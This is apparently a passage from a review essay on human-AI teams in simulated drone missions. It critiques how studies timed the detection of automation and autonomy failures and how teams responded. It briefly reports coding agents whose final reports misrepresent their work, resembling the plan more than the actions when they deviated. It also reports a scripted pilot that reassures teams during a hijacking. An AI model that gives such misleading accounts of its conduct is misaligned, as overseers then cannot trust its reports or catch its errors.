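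Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested 193 people on 120 missions each with an automated adviser. Everyone saw the adviser's final scores for each vehicle. Half also saw how it had calculated them, including which hazards it had taken into account. If it had overlooked a thunderstorm, for instance, the storm's symbol was missing from the chart. The extra detail cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds, but it had no overall effect on how often people rejected wrong advice. When the adviser was 90% reliable, people rejected 65% of its wrong advice with the extra detail and 67% without it.

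Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found much the same with 131 people and an adviser that was right 75% of the time. With greater transparency, participants accepted correct advice more often (up from about 86% to 91%) and made correct decisions faster (in 10.68 seconds, down from 11.67). They rejected wrong advice about as often as before, with the rate rising only from 72% to 73%.

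The faster decisions in these two experiments do not show that people noticed errors sooner, because both average decision times combine correct acceptances with correct rejections. At the rates Tatasciore and colleagues report, about four in five correct decisions were acceptances, so the average could fall even if people took just as long to spot a mistake. Participants also had to judge every recommendation as it appeared, whereas a photographer in the drone mission gets no prompt to consider whether the pilot is wrong.

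Tatasciore and colleagues also tested whether an adviser should report its uncertainty. About half the participants saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90% or 60%. They rejected 74% of wrong advice when the adviser was somewhat confident and 64% when it was highly confident, but they also accepted less of the correct advice when it was somewhat confident (87% compared with 91%). The label changed how willing people were to agree, but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. Overall, participants who saw it did no better than those who did not.

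*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, reports more encouraging results. In one study it includes, greater transparency helped operators reject wrong proposals as well as accept correct ones. The review also reports faster responses to system upsets and some evidence that operators steered drones away from hazards sooner. These response times are closer to a measure of detection time, but they concern trouble in the system or its surroundings rather than mistakes by the agent itself.

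The most direct timing evidence comes from a small experiment with an agent that searches the web. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people finished answers, half of them wrong, with a record of the agent's work. One interface listed the steps and screenshots. The other added the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant evidence. People took an average of 271 seconds to correctly judge an answer wrong with the first interface and 230 seconds with the second. With so few people, the confidence interval for the effect includes no improvement.

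Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, but people's average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The interface may have contributed to this, because it put a green tick beside any requirement that the agent's record described as complete, even if the record was wrong. In an earlier study in the same series, participants often defended a wrong answer by pointing to the agent's "reasonable" process, so an explanation can give people one more innocent interpretation of an agent's faulty behaviour.

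This is a general difficulty with asking an agent to describe its own conduct. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,851 sessions with real developers. A report mentioned about one action in eleven. Much of that omission is harmless, since a summary is supposed to leave things out. More worryingly, the further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. A developer who relies on the report therefore tends to get a less faithful account when the agent has done something unexpected.

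A signal that does not depend on the agent's account avoids this problem. In the drone mission, an alarm could sound whenever the aircraft left a target before the photographer had marked the picture as good. The early departure would then be as explicit as a blank field. But a designer can build such an alarm only when a machine can check the agent's conduct against a clear standard, which is much harder when a pilot has misunderstood what its teammates want.

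## What the team experiments show about detection time

If a blank field is easier to recognise than an early departure, people should also recognise it sooner. Testing this requires measuring detection time, from the start of a fault until someone recognises that something is wrong. The experimenters started every fault in the drone missions themselves, so they knew to the second when it began. They could not directly observe when a participant recognised the fault, so they measured what followed: chat messages, changes in the team's pattern of activity, and whether the team got its photograph.

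### Times taken from the chat log

The claim that teams coped better with automation failures comes from a two-page paper on the ten-mission experiment. In it, Demir and colleagues used a framework from the human-factors researchers Robert Hoffman and Peter Hancock, which breaks resilience down into durations, including the time a system takes to recognise and characterise an anomaly and the time it takes to set and achieve new goals. Demir and colleagues scored two durations, the time taken to design a new process and the time required to implement it. They calculated both from when each team member sent messages and expressed them as shares of the 2,400-second mission, so 120 seconds would count as 0.05.

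The framework includes recognition, but neither score measures it separately. The design time may include it, since a team can't design a response to a fault it hasn't noticed. Demir and colleagues report that teams were more resilient and made better progress towards targets during automation failures than during autonomy failures. They don't give an average for either duration or the number of seconds to detection. They suggest slower identification of autonomy failures as one possible explanation for the result, but they did not measure it. Grimm and colleagues cite a longer technical report, submitted to the Office of Naval Research in 2020, for how long the failures lasted, but quote no detection times from it.

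Team members report a fault some time after they notice it, and that delay may differ between automation and autonomy failures. Suppose the photographer's flight data vanish. The photographer notices after 5 seconds and asks for the figures 10 seconds later. In another mission, the pilot turns away early. The photographer again notices after 5 seconds but waits 40 seconds before sending a message, in case the aircraft comes back. The messages would appear in the chat log 15 seconds after the data vanished and 45 seconds after the early turn, even though the photographer noticed both failures equally quickly.

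A more serious problem is that the pilot alerted teams to most of the automation failures. In the schedule that Grimm and colleagues print, seven of the nine failures removed readouts from the pilot's screen (six of nine in Lematta's version). The pilot was an experimenter who knew about the failure in advance and, following a script, asked the humans for the missing figures. The first message about the fault therefore came from someone who did not have to detect it. The humans still had to work out what the pilot needed, but they had a prompt, which they did not get when the failure was an early departure. If teams responded faster to automation failures, the script may explain some of the difference.

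### From system states to entropy

A more elaborate method, called layered dynamics, tracks everything the team and the aircraft do. *Evaluating sociotechnical dynamics in a simulated remotely-piloted aircraft system* presents the method and applies it to four unplanned autonomy failures. Grimm (2020) then used it to time teams' responses to the planned failures in *Dynamical Analysis and Modeling of Team Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*. The 2023 paper by Grimm and colleagues develops that analysis.

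The quantity they timed is reorganisation, a change in the team's pattern of messages, controls and vehicle states. The calculation has four steps:

1. Every second, the software records 39 signals in three layers. Nine signals cover messages between team members, nine cover the aircraft and 21 cover the controls. Each signal takes one of a few values. Airspeed, for example, can be rising, falling, constant or in an alarm state.
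2. A program joins the values for that second into one label, which stands for the state of the layer. It does the same for all three layers together, to get the state of the whole system.
3. The program takes the last 120 labels and calculates their Shannon entropy, a measure of how varied they are. It then moves the 120-second window forward by one second and repeats the calculation.
4. Within each failure, it marks the entropy values that lie outside a 99% confidence interval and notes when they occur.

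The formula for entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the window that the layer spends in state i. If the layer stays in one state for all 120 seconds, the entropy is 0. If it spends 60 seconds in each of two states, the entropy is 1 bit, and with 30 seconds in each of four states it is 2 bits. The maximum is about 6.9 bits, for a layer that never repeats a state.

Gorman (2021), in *Modeling Human-Autonomy Team Coordination using Layered Dynamics*, gives a small example of the coding, with four components observed for six seconds:

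| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the system | 48 | 176 | 2224 | 2049 | 129 | 129 |

The numbers are only labels, so it doesn't matter that 2224 is larger than 48. In these six seconds, four labels occur once, with a share of 1/6 each, and the label 129 occurs twice, with a share of 1/3. The entropy is therefore 4 × (1/6) × log₂ 6 + (1/3) × log₂ 3, or about 2.25 bits. Six different labels would have given 2.58 bits.

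The program uses the times when people send and read messages and ignores the words. "The pilot is at the wrong altitude" and "Got the photo" look identical to it if they have the same sender and recipient. So entropy can rise either because somebody has reported the fault or because the team is chatting about the next target.

### Initial, Peak and End

Grimm and colleagues derive three relaxation times from the marked values, all counted from the start of the failure:

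- **Initial** is the time until entropy first leaves the confidence interval.
- **Peak** is the time until entropy reaches its most extreme value.
- **End** is the time of the last value outside the interval.

They interpret these as the times at which the team begins to respond, adapts and recovers. The initial time looks most like a detection time, but even by their description it includes both recognising the need for a change and starting to make it.

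They also calculated the same three times for the novelty of the reorganisation. For each moment, an algorithm finds earlier moments with similar entropy, averages what entropy did over the 20 seconds that followed them, and uses the average as a forecast. Novelty is the gap between the forecast and what entropy did. A large gap means the team's activity has departed from its earlier pattern, whether entropy rose or fell.

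The way the confidence interval was calculated limits what these times can show about detection. Grimm and colleagues calculated it from the entropy values within each failure so that every failure would yield all three times, which means a team has all three even if it noticed nothing.

A hypothetical team never realises that the pilot has misread the required altitude. Its entropy stays near 3 bits for almost the whole failure, rising briefly to 3.4 around second 200, when the aircraft turns towards the next waypoint. Because the rest of the record is flat, this small rise stands out and gives the team relaxation times of about 200 seconds. A second team notices the error at second 150 and responds with a burst of messages and corrections. Its entropy reaches 5 bits around second 200, yet its relaxation times are about the same. An interval based on routine flight could have left the first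 team without a score, which would have been more informative.

The faulty agent also contributes to the measurement. Changes in heading, speed and altitude all count towards entropy in the vehicle layer, so an early departure can raise it before either human has noticed. The length of the window adds some lag. Thirty seconds into a failure, a 120-second window still contains 90 seconds of flight from before the failure.

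### The link with efficiency

Grimm and colleagues predicted that teams with shorter relaxation times would perform better. The ten-mission experiment supports this prediction most strongly for autonomy failures. In the vehicle layer, the correlations between relaxation time and target processing efficiency were −0.32 for the Initial measure and −0.33 for the Peak and End measures. Teams whose aircraft showed its unusual activity sooner tended to lose fewer points at the affected target. At −0.33, relaxation time accounts for about 11% of the variation in efficiency.

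No such link with efficiency appeared for automation failures. Some relaxation times correlated weakly with the overcome score and with a score for the whole mission, but no correlation was stronger than about 0.21. Most ran in the opposite direction to the hypothesis, with slower reorganisation associated with slightly better results.

These figures come from 192 correlations, covering two kinds of failure, two measures (entropy and novelty), four performance scores, four layers and three times (Initial, Peak and End). At the usual 5% threshold, about 10 would be significant by chance if none of the variables were related. Grimm and colleagues list 32, but many of them repeat each other. Correlations with a given score are usually almost identical at all three times, probably because entropy leaves the interval in one short burst. The 32 results therefore amount to about 13 separate ones.

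Grimm and colleagues decided against a strict correction for the number of tests, because it would have hidden real effects, and focused on correlations stronger than 0.3. Only the three correlations in the vehicle layer were that strong. Their significance is probably also overstated, because the calculation pools repeated failures from the same 22 teams, and a team that is slow in one mission is likely to be slow in the next.

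The pattern was different in the training experiment, which used 30 other teams. The table lists the significant correlations between relaxation times and target processing efficiency in both experiments.

| Failure | Ten-mission experiment | Training experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −0.32 to −0.33 (vehicle), −0.24 to −0.27 (whole system) | None |
| Automation | None | About −0.28 (vehicle) |
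| Hybrid | Not included | About −0.52 (novelty of communication) |
| Communication cut | Not included | None |
| Power-down | Not included | About −0.40 (whole system) |
| Hijacking | Not analysed | −0.41 to −0.43 (novelty in the vehicle layer) |

The link for autonomy failures disappeared, and a somewhat weaker one appeared for automation failures. In autonomy failures, longer relaxation times now went with better overall mission scores, with correlations of up to 0.33. Grimm and colleagues consider their prediction supported because most of the sizeable correlations across the two experiments have the expected sign. They also acknowledge that so many correlations are hard to interpret cleanly, and that it is hard to predict which layer will matter in which failure. The method merits further study, but these results are a poor basis for concluding that people detect one kind of failure faster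 than the other.

The correlation in the vehicle layer could also arise if teams did not differ in how fast they detected the fault. Efficiency falls by one point for every second inside the target's radius, so a team that gets its photograph quickly loses fewer points. Its aircraft can also turn or change speed earlier to fly on, which shortens the relaxation time. Two teams that noticed the fault at the same moment could therefore differ on both measures because one photographer was better with the camera.

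Grimm and colleagues also compared relaxation times with ground truth resilience, which is a team's efficiency at the next target minus its efficiency at the affected one. One team scored 622 during an autonomy failure and 935 at the next target, a difference of 313. Another scored 938 and then 974, a difference of 36, because the failure had hardly hurt it. Longer relaxation times went with larger differences (correlations of 0.20 to 0.30), so slower teams tended to have more efficiency to regain. But a score of 622 can mean 378 seconds inside the radius with a good photograph or 178 seconds without one, and neither number shows when somebody saw the problem.

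*Layered Dynamics and System Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams Under Degraded Conditions* (Grimm, Demir and colleagues, 2019) analyzed the same 22 teams and found that low-performing teams prepared poorly for targets because they took too long to interact with the technology. That delay may include late detection of failures, but teams also prepare for targets during routine flight, so the low performers may equally have been slow at everything.

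### How many failures the teams overcame

The overcome score records only whether the team solved the failure, so it avoids the difficulties of timing. According to *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, teams overcame more automation failures and fewer autonomy failures as the missions went on. They did worse against the hijacking than against either type of failure. The paper gives the direction of these trends but no percentages.

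Lematta sorted 19 teams into three groups by performance and reports averages that combine all kinds of failure. The seven weakest teams overcame an average of 1.145 failures per mission, the seven in the middle 1.429, and the five strongest 1.8. The schedule contained 19 failures. If the averages cover only the nine missions that had failures, the weakest group overcame 54% of them, the middle group 68% and the strongest 85%. If they also cover the baseline mission, the figures are 60%, 75% and 95%. Some difference between the groups is inevitable because Lematta formed them by performance.

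On the lower estimate, the strongest teams missed about three of the 19 failures in the combined figures. Even if all three were autonomy failures, these teams overcame about six of the nine they met. The pilot's faults were therefore clear enough for some teams to deal with most of them in seven minutes. The combined figures don't show how well the weakest group handled autonomy failures. It overcame about ten failures, which could have been all nine automation failures and one other, or a fairly even mixture.

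The opposite trends are harder to explain by detection alone. A participant who has seen the pilot leave early in Mission 3 should suspect it sooner in Mission 7, so practice ought to have helped with autonomy failures at least as much as with lost displays. Teams may have become less willing to deal with the pilot, or the later failures may have been harder.

The schedule makes the second possibility serious. In Grimm and colleagues' version, Missions 2, 3 and 4 contained one autonomy failure of each variant: the repeated question, the early departure and the wrong settings. Missions 8, 9 and 10 contained only the wrong-settings failure, which probably gives the humans fewer clues than a repeated question does. Among the automation failures, the photographer's display loss, which had a shorter time limit, occurred only in Missions 2 and 6. The late missions therefore had the longer limit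 for every automation failure, and in each one the pilot asked for help. Lematta's version is less lopsided, with both an early departure and a display loss for the photographer in Mission 9. In either version, the trends reflect both practice and a change in the failures the teams faced.

### The hijacking as a test of noticing

Most scores for whether a team overcame a failure depend on both noticing it and repairing it, and the repair can fail even when the team notices quickly. A photographer may spot the wrong altitude immediately and repeat the right one three times, but still run out of time because the pilot does not register it. The hijacking needed much less repair. *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) explains that one chat message to Intelligence was enough. The experimenters then aborted the mission and counted the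 failure as overcome.

During training, the experimenters pointed out the enemy waypoint to the navigators and told them that the team should avoid it and alert Intelligence if the aircraft headed there. Teams also had ten minutes for this failure, longer than for any other in the experiment. They still did poorly, which suggests that many teams either did not notice where the aircraft was going or did not act on it.

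The overcome score comes closest to measuring detection here, but this is the failure that fits least well into either class. It happened only once, at the end of the hardest mission, and the navigators had learned about the waypoint in training at least a week earlier. Even a fault that is explicit in principle, as an aircraft heading for a forbidden place surely is, can go unreported when people are busy and a teammate tells them that all is well.

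### Two teams in Mission 10

*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* compares two teams in that final mission, one with high target processing efficiency and one with low. Every member of the high-performing team sent messages more often during each failure than their counterpart on the other team, and the team overcame all the failures, including the hijacking.

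The low-performing team communicated more during the automation failure and also overcame it, but then failed to overcome the autonomy failure or the hijacking. The navigator sent no messages during the autonomy failure. According to the paper, the photographer either did not anticipate what the others needed during the hijacking or was unaware of the attack.

This pattern would fit the idea that lost displays are easier to recognise, but the navigator's silence has other possible explanations. The autonomy failure in Mission 10 was the wrong-settings one, and according to Grimm and colleagues, the photographer had to repeat the correct settings until the pilot applied them. A navigator could have seen the wrong altitude and left it to the photographer, trusted the pilot to correct it, or been busy planning the next stretch of a crowded route. The team's success with the automation failure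 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because in this mission the pilot had lost its readouts and asked for them.

To measure how repetitive each team's communication was, the researchers recorded whether each member sent a message in each minute of the mission. They then calculated determinism, the share of recurring patterns that form part of a longer repeated sequence. The high-performing team scored 48% and the low-performing team 54%. The paper calls the better team's communication more rigid, although a lower score should mean that it was less rigid. The data show only whether someone sent a message in a given minute, so they cannot be used to time recognition to within a few seconds. The two teams were chosen as illustrations, so comparing them does not establish how common either pattern was.

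### What the scores allow one to infer

An overcome score of 1 puts a rough upper limit on detection time. A team that solved an autonomy failure by correcting the pilot must have noticed the mistake early enough to repair it within the 420 seconds that the failure lasted. For the photographer's display loss, the limit is 300 seconds, though McNeese and colleagues give 400 seconds for automation failures in general. These limits are too loose to show which kind of failure teams detected faster, since a team that noticed after 10 seconds and one that noticed after four minutes can both score 1.

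Some teams may also have scored 1 without recognising a fault. In the repeated-question failure, a patient navigator can solve the problem by answering the pilot a third time, while thinking that the pilot normally behaves this way.

The laboratory also recorded a measure better suited to studying detection, which Lematta calls Coordinated Awareness of Situation in Teams. For each failure, researchers coded the interactions the team used to coordinate its perception of the event, the interactions it used to coordinate its actions, and whether it overcame the failure. Lematta's own analysis did not use these codes. Researchers could use them to distinguish teams that never shared any sign of the fault from teams that discussed it and still missed the photograph. With the times in the chat log, they could also identify when a human first mentioned each fault, although this would be later than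 detection by however long the person hesitated before typing.

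## How teams respond once a fault has appeared

When the photographer's flight data disappear, the team has to work out which other member still has them and get the figures to the photographer. If the AI pilot misreads an altitude instead, the correct figure may already be in the chat, but somebody has to notice the mistake and keep correcting it until the aircraft climbs.

Johnson and colleagues compared the three most effective and the three least effective teams in the ten-mission experiment. They concluded that teams should respond to automation failures by sharing information promptly between workstations, and to autonomy failures by persisting with the agent. Six teams are a small sample, and the experimenters had written both solutions into the script, in which a confused pilot eventually responded to repeated messages. Persistence would be the wrong policy with an agent that never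 does.

### Rerouting around a lost display

Suppose the aircraft is close to H-area when the photographer's readouts go blank. The photographer first messages a teammate to ask for the distance and bearing to the target. Either teammate could provide them, but the photographer has to know or guess whose screen still shows the data, because nobody needs to send such a request in a normal mission.

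The navigator reads the figures off the screen and replies that the distance is 4.5 miles and the bearing 250. The wording should come easily, because participants had cheat sheets beside them, which Lematta reproduces, and the navigator's contains almost exactly this sentence, though as a sample message to the pilot and not to the recipient here.

The answer soon goes out of date. At 180 knots the aircraft covers three nautical miles a minute, so a distance of 4.5 nautical miles would shrink to 1.5 within a minute. A good navigator therefore keeps sending updates without waiting to be asked again. Meanwhile the photographer agrees on a height with the pilot as usual, takes the picture and tells both teammates. The team has then overcome the failure, even if the screen is still blank.

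Every message in this exchange has a visible result. The photographer asks for a number and either gets it or gets no answer, in which case the photographer can ask the other teammate.

### Persisting with a confused pilot

Suppose all the screens work and the photographer has asked the pilot to climb above 3,000 feet for H-area. The pilot doesn't reply, which is normal because it is not scripted to confirm that it has understood. The aircraft arrives at 2,500 feet and stays there. The photographer has to notice the altitude, remember the request, and decide that the aircraft isn't just slow to climb.

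The photographer resends the instruction and again gets no reply. Only the altitude readout can show whether the message worked, and it takes time to change. If it hasn't changed after half a minute, the photographer can send the same words a third time, rephrase them, ask the navigator to try, or give up on the target.

The script rewards repeating the correct figure, but repetition is a poor strategy in most troubleshooting. Someone who has just seen a correct message fail has good reason to suspect the message, especially after reading a cheat sheet full of warnings about cryptic wording. Eventually the aircraft climbs, and the photographer gets the picture and tells the pilot to move on.

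Persistence is a better response to the two comprehension failures than to the early departure. One order to return to H-area should correct an early departure if someone sends it in time.

### Messages per minute

The researchers used chat logs from the ten-mission experiment to measure how much the teams' communication changed. Two experimenters independently coded the messages. They counted status updates, suggestions and planning ahead as pushing information, and inquiries about others' status and repeated requests as pulling it. The researchers then divided the counts by the minutes a team spent on each failure or flying without one. They also ranked the 22 teams by mission score, target processing efficiency and number of failures overcome, and sorted them into eight high-performing, seven medium-performing and seven low-performing teams.

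| Messages per minute | No failure | Automation failure | Autonomy failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pushing, all teams** | 1.09 | 1.48 | 1.73 |
| High-performing | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Medium | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| Low-performing | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| **Pulling, all teams** | 0.78 | 1.21 | 1.43 |
| High-performing | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| Medium | 0.68 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Low-performing | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.39 |

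Teams pushed and pulled information most during autonomy failures, but the difference from automation failures was modest. They made 1.73 pushes a minute during autonomy failures and 1.48 during automation failures, a difference of fewer than two messages over seven minutes. The difference was about three messages for high-performing teams and about half a message for low-performing teams.

High-performing teams adjusted their communication to the kind of failure, and medium-performing teams did so less. Low-performing teams communicated more during failures than at other times, but their rates did not differ significantly between automation and autonomy failures. They may not have recognised that the pilot was misbehaving, or they may have recognised it but not known that it required more messages than a lost display.

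The high-performing teams pushed more information, sending it before anyone asked, and also pulled more, by requesting it from teammates. The researchers had expected the better teams to push more and pull less as failures became harder, because sending a figure unprompted saves a message and earlier research on all-human teams had linked this habit to good performance under pressure. The total number of chat messages did not differ between the three groups, so the better teams were not simply more talkative.

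Two features of the calculation make the differences hard to interpret. Failures always occurred at targets, where teams have to exchange settings and feedback anyway, while the time without failures included flying between targets, so some of the rise above the no-failure rate may come from being at a target. How quickly a team repairs a fault also affects its rate. A team that repairs a fault with six pushes in three minutes scores 2.0 a minute, while one that sends ten pushes in seven minutes scores 1.4. The researchers grouped teams by efficiency and failures overcome, so the high-performing teams may have higher rates partly because they finished sooner.

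### The pilot's own questions

The rates include messages from the pilot, a supposed AI played by an experimenter following a script. The researchers applied the same codes to the pilot as to the humans, and the coding guide that Lematta reprints uses several of the pilot's messages as examples. A message therefore counts as pulling when the pilot asks again for an altitude it has already received, or requests figures after losing its readouts.

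The experimenters' script thus produced part of the pulling rate, which makes the rate a doubtful measure of how people respond. But the script probably does not explain why pulling was higher in autonomy failures. The repeated-question failure occurred in only two of the nine missions with failures, whereas the pilot lost its readouts, and had to ask for them, in six or seven. Unless the confused pilot asked far more often than the pilot without readouts, the script should have raised the pulling rate more in automation failures. Pulling during autonomy failures also peaked in Mission 5, at 1.73 a minute, when the fault was an early departure rather than repeated questions. Mission 5 came right after the break of one to two weeks, so people may have asked more questions because they were out of practice.

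The pilot's ordinary script is to ask for missing information after waiting 60 seconds, so a slow team gets more questions than a prompt one. During automation failures, low-performing teams had a higher pulling rate than medium-performing teams (1.35 against 1.04). This could be because their members asked more questions, or because they kept the pilot waiting and the pilot asked more.

The coding guide also doesn't clearly separate pushing from pulling. It counts a repeated request as pulling, whether the sender wants information or an action. If the photographer tells the pilot to climb, the message counts as a suggestion, which is pushing. If the photographer repeats it, the second message can count as pulling, although its purpose is the same. Because autonomy failures require persistence, this coding rule alone may raise the pulling rate.

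Teams' responses seem to depend heavily on the particular fault. In Missions 4 and 8, the pilot applied the wrong settings, and pushing rose while pulling fell. The researchers interpreted this as teams communicating more efficiently under the most severe failures. A simpler explanation is that a pilot that has misread an altitude has no reason to ask for it. But this doesn't fully explain the pattern, because Mission 10 had the same fault and more pulling than Mission 8.

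The chat log records who sent each message, so researchers could recalculate the rates from human messages alone. They would also need to separate information that people volunteered from answers to the pilot's questions, because the code for status updates covers both and only volunteered information is pushing by the usual definition.

### New messages and repeated ones

Lematta measured how often teams sent novel messages in the same chat. A message counted as novel if its content, sender or recipient was new for that team, but routine coordination about targets did not count. Lematta's three groups contained 19 teams in total, and the results are averages per mission.

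High-performing teams sent about 46 novel messages, low-performing teams 36 and medium teams 22. Only the difference between the high-performing and medium teams was statistically significant, and only at a lenient threshold, which Lematta chose because there were so few teams. Sending more novel messages evidently does not by itself make a team perform better, since the low-performing teams sent more than the medium ones. Lematta suggests that low-performing teams may have sent new messages that were irrelevant or badly timed. For instance, a navigator might waste the team's time by starting to describe waypoints that are not targets.

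Novel messages were more common in the first session than in the second, except in Mission 10, which had the staged cyberattack. Lematta takes this to support the idea that new kinds of failure prompt new kinds of message. But Mission 1, which had no failures, had about 43 novel messages, nearly as many as Mission 10's 45. Many messages in a team's first mission are bound to be new, so some of the later decline is probably due to familiarity.

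The counts of novel messages do not separate automation failures from autonomy failures. Even if they did, the comparison would favour automation failures, because a measure of novelty can detect rerouting but misses almost all persistence. When the navigator reads out the distance to the photographer, the message has a new recipient and may well count as novel. When the photographer sends the pilot the same correct altitude three times, the repeats do not count, although the failure requires them.

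### How much the whole system reorganised

Grimm and colleagues measured teams' reorganisation by how varied their messages, controls and vehicle states were in a moving two-minute window. In the ten-mission experiment, teams reorganised more on average during autonomy failures than during automation failures (p = .003), and more during automation failures than in routine flight (p = .008). However, the difference between routine flight and the two kinds of failure accounted for only about 7% of the variation in the measurements.

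Grimm and colleagues found that high-, medium- and low-performing teams had similar levels of reorganisation overall and similar increases during failures. They had predicted that better teams would reorganise more when something failed.

This fits the message counts better than it seems to. High-performing teams pushed and pulled information at higher rates, but the groups did not differ in how many messages they sent in total. The better teams may have differed mainly in what they said, which is not part of the reorganisation calculation.

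In an earlier analysis of the same teams, however, Grimm and colleagues (2019) reported that teams that reorganised more in the vehicle and communication layers adapted better to both kinds of failure. The later comparison pooled all the layers, which could have hidden a link confined to two of them.

### Recovery and robustness

A team can handle a failure well by continuing to work almost as efficiently as before, which Grimm and colleagues call robustness, or by losing efficiency and then regaining it, which they call recovery. Their ground truth resilience score, the change in efficiency from the affected target to the next, is meant to reflect both.

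Of the two teams already compared on this score, the one whose efficiency changed by only 35.75 points was robust, because the failure had barely affected it. The other, which gained 312.81 points, had lost much of its efficiency at the affected target but was nearly as efficient as the robust team by the next target.

A high score is therefore not better than a low one, and a low score is ambiguous. A team that performs badly at both targets also has a small change. To tell these cases apart, Grimm and colleagues classified teams from both experiments by their most frequent pattern:

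- 29 did well at both the affected target and the next one.
- 9 did badly at the affected target and well at the next.
- 19 did badly at both.
- None did well at the affected target and badly at the next.

These counts add up to 57, although only 52 teams took part, possibly because some teams had two equally frequent patterns and were counted twice. Even so, teams that did badly at both targets were about twice as common as teams that recovered. Many of the teams that struggled with a failure also struggled without one, so general skill may explain their trouble better than the fault does.

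Grimm and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between efficiency at the affected target and the change score (−0.63 for autonomy failures), and took it as support for their distinction between robust and recovering teams. However, the way the change score is calculated would produce a similar correlation by itself. Efficiency at the affected target is subtracted from a second efficiency, so a low value at the affected target raises the change score. If the two efficiencies were unrelated and equally variable, the correlation between efficiency at the affected target and the change score would be −1/√2, or about −0.71.

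The second team may also have recovered only because the fault ended. The scripted faults were attached to particular targets and ended after a set time, so a team that never noticed the pilot's mistake could still do well at the next target, where the pilot was behaving normally again. In that case, the change of 312.81 would measure the fault's effect and would be little evidence of how the team responded.

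### Whether autonomy failures are more complex

Grimm and colleagues infer from the greater reorganisation that autonomy failures "may have been more complex" than automation failures. Johnson and colleagues, however, say that autonomy failures required "less complex coordination" to repair. They base this on the training experiment, where practice in prompt, routine communication helped teams with autonomy failures but not with automation failures. They suggest that automation failures also demanded flexibility, such as sending messages through a different teammate.

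Part of the disagreement arises because the experiments tested different sets of failures. In the ten-mission experiment, every automation failure was a lost display. The training experiment added the communication cut and the power-down, which need more elaborate workarounds, and teams became more likely to fail to overcome automation failures between Mission 2 and Mission 4. Johnson and colleagues could be right about the automation failures they tested even if their claim doesn't hold for a single blank screen.

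Grimm and colleagues define a failure as more complex if it combines several faults, so one lost display and one misread altitude count as equally complex. By that definition, the hybrid failure, which combined lost readouts with an early departure, should be more complex than a single fault. Yet in the training experiment, single autonomy failures produced the most reorganisation, more than the failures that the researchers had designed to be complex. Practice may partly explain this, since the hybrid failure came later. Still, if a combined failure can produce less reorganisation than a single one, greater reorganisation is weak evidence of complexity.

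The analysis of pushing and pulling information cannot settle the question because it treated autonomy failures as more complex from the start, then interpreted the higher message rates as a response to that complexity.

"Complex" could mean hard to recognise or hard to repair, and a fault can be one without the other. The photographer easily recognises the communication cut from an error message, but every message to the pilot then has to go through the navigator, which takes three people and a route they do not normally use. A misread altitude is harder to spot, but one person can repair it by sending one message through the usual channel, perhaps several times, which can be slow and frustrating without being complex. If "complex" refers to the repair, Johnson and colleagues are right that autonomy failures need simpler coordination, but these failures could still be harder overall because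 people recognise them late or give up too early.

Deciding between these explanations would require splitting each response at the point where a human first mentions the fault. Autonomy failures should take longer before that message if they are harder to recognize, and longer after it if they are harder to repair.

Lematta, Graham and colleagues made a similar division in 2021 with teams doing reconnaissance in the video game Minecraft. In one mission, a vehicle could suddenly see only three blocks ahead while its team was taking a civilian to a helicopter. One team took 278 seconds to adapt and the other took 841. The faster team also spent a smaller share of the event carrying out its solution. The abstract covers two teams, chosen because one had responded well and the other badly. Both of its faults were in equipment, so it demonstrates a method but doesn't compare the two kinds of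 failure. Demir, McNeese and colleagues used the same underlying framework for the drone missions in *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams Operating Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, which suggests that the chat logs could support such a comparison.

The logs could also show how teams made repairs. Counting the different routes that messages took would measure how complex the coordination was, and counting how often people repeated a correct instruction would measure persistence. A new experiment could better separate recognition from repair by telling half the teams about each fault as it begins. If the informed teams still did worse with a misbehaving pilot than with a lost display, late recognition could not explain the difference.

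## Trust, self-doubt and training

Demir and colleagues suggested in 2019 that people trusted the pilot too much and themselves too little, but they reported no data on trust or self-confidence. The idea is still plausible, and it matters to designers because a person who notices a fault but defers to the machine needs different help from one who never notices it.

The difference between automation and autonomy failures that overtrust has to explain may be small. McNeese and colleagues report that 65% of the 22 teams overcame automation failures and 64% overcame autonomy failures. Teams did better with automation failures on message times and target processing efficiency, so the advantage was probably in how quickly and smoothly they worked. Overtrust could still explain why so many autonomy failures went unsolved. It could also explain why only 41% of teams overcame the hijacking, since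 the pilot sent messages assuring them that the aircraft was on course.

### Three ways to let a failure run

Suppose the photographer has asked for more than 3,000 feet and the aircraft arrives at 2,500. The photographer might leave the mistake uncorrected for any of these reasons:

- The photographer assumes that the pilot has followed the instruction and doesn't look at the altitude.
- The photographer sees 2,500 feet but decides that the message must have been unclear, or that the mistake lies in the camera settings.
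- The photographer knows that the pilot is wrong but stays silent, perhaps expecting the navigator to deal with it.

Overtrust, which researchers who study single operators call complacency, is the obvious explanation when people don't check the pilot, and self-doubt is the obvious one when they blame themselves for a failure. Silence is harder to interpret, because someone who trusts the pilot may wait for it to correct itself, while someone who has lost all trust in it may think another message is a waste of time. The chat log looks the same in both cases, so a team that lets a failure continue may trust the pilot too much or too little.

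Self-blame may do little harm when the pilot has misread an altitude. A photographer who thinks their own message was unclear will probably send it again, which is the right response. Self-blame is more harmful when the pilot leaves early, because a photographer who wrongly believes they reported a good picture too soon may move on to the next target.

### What the trust questionnaires found

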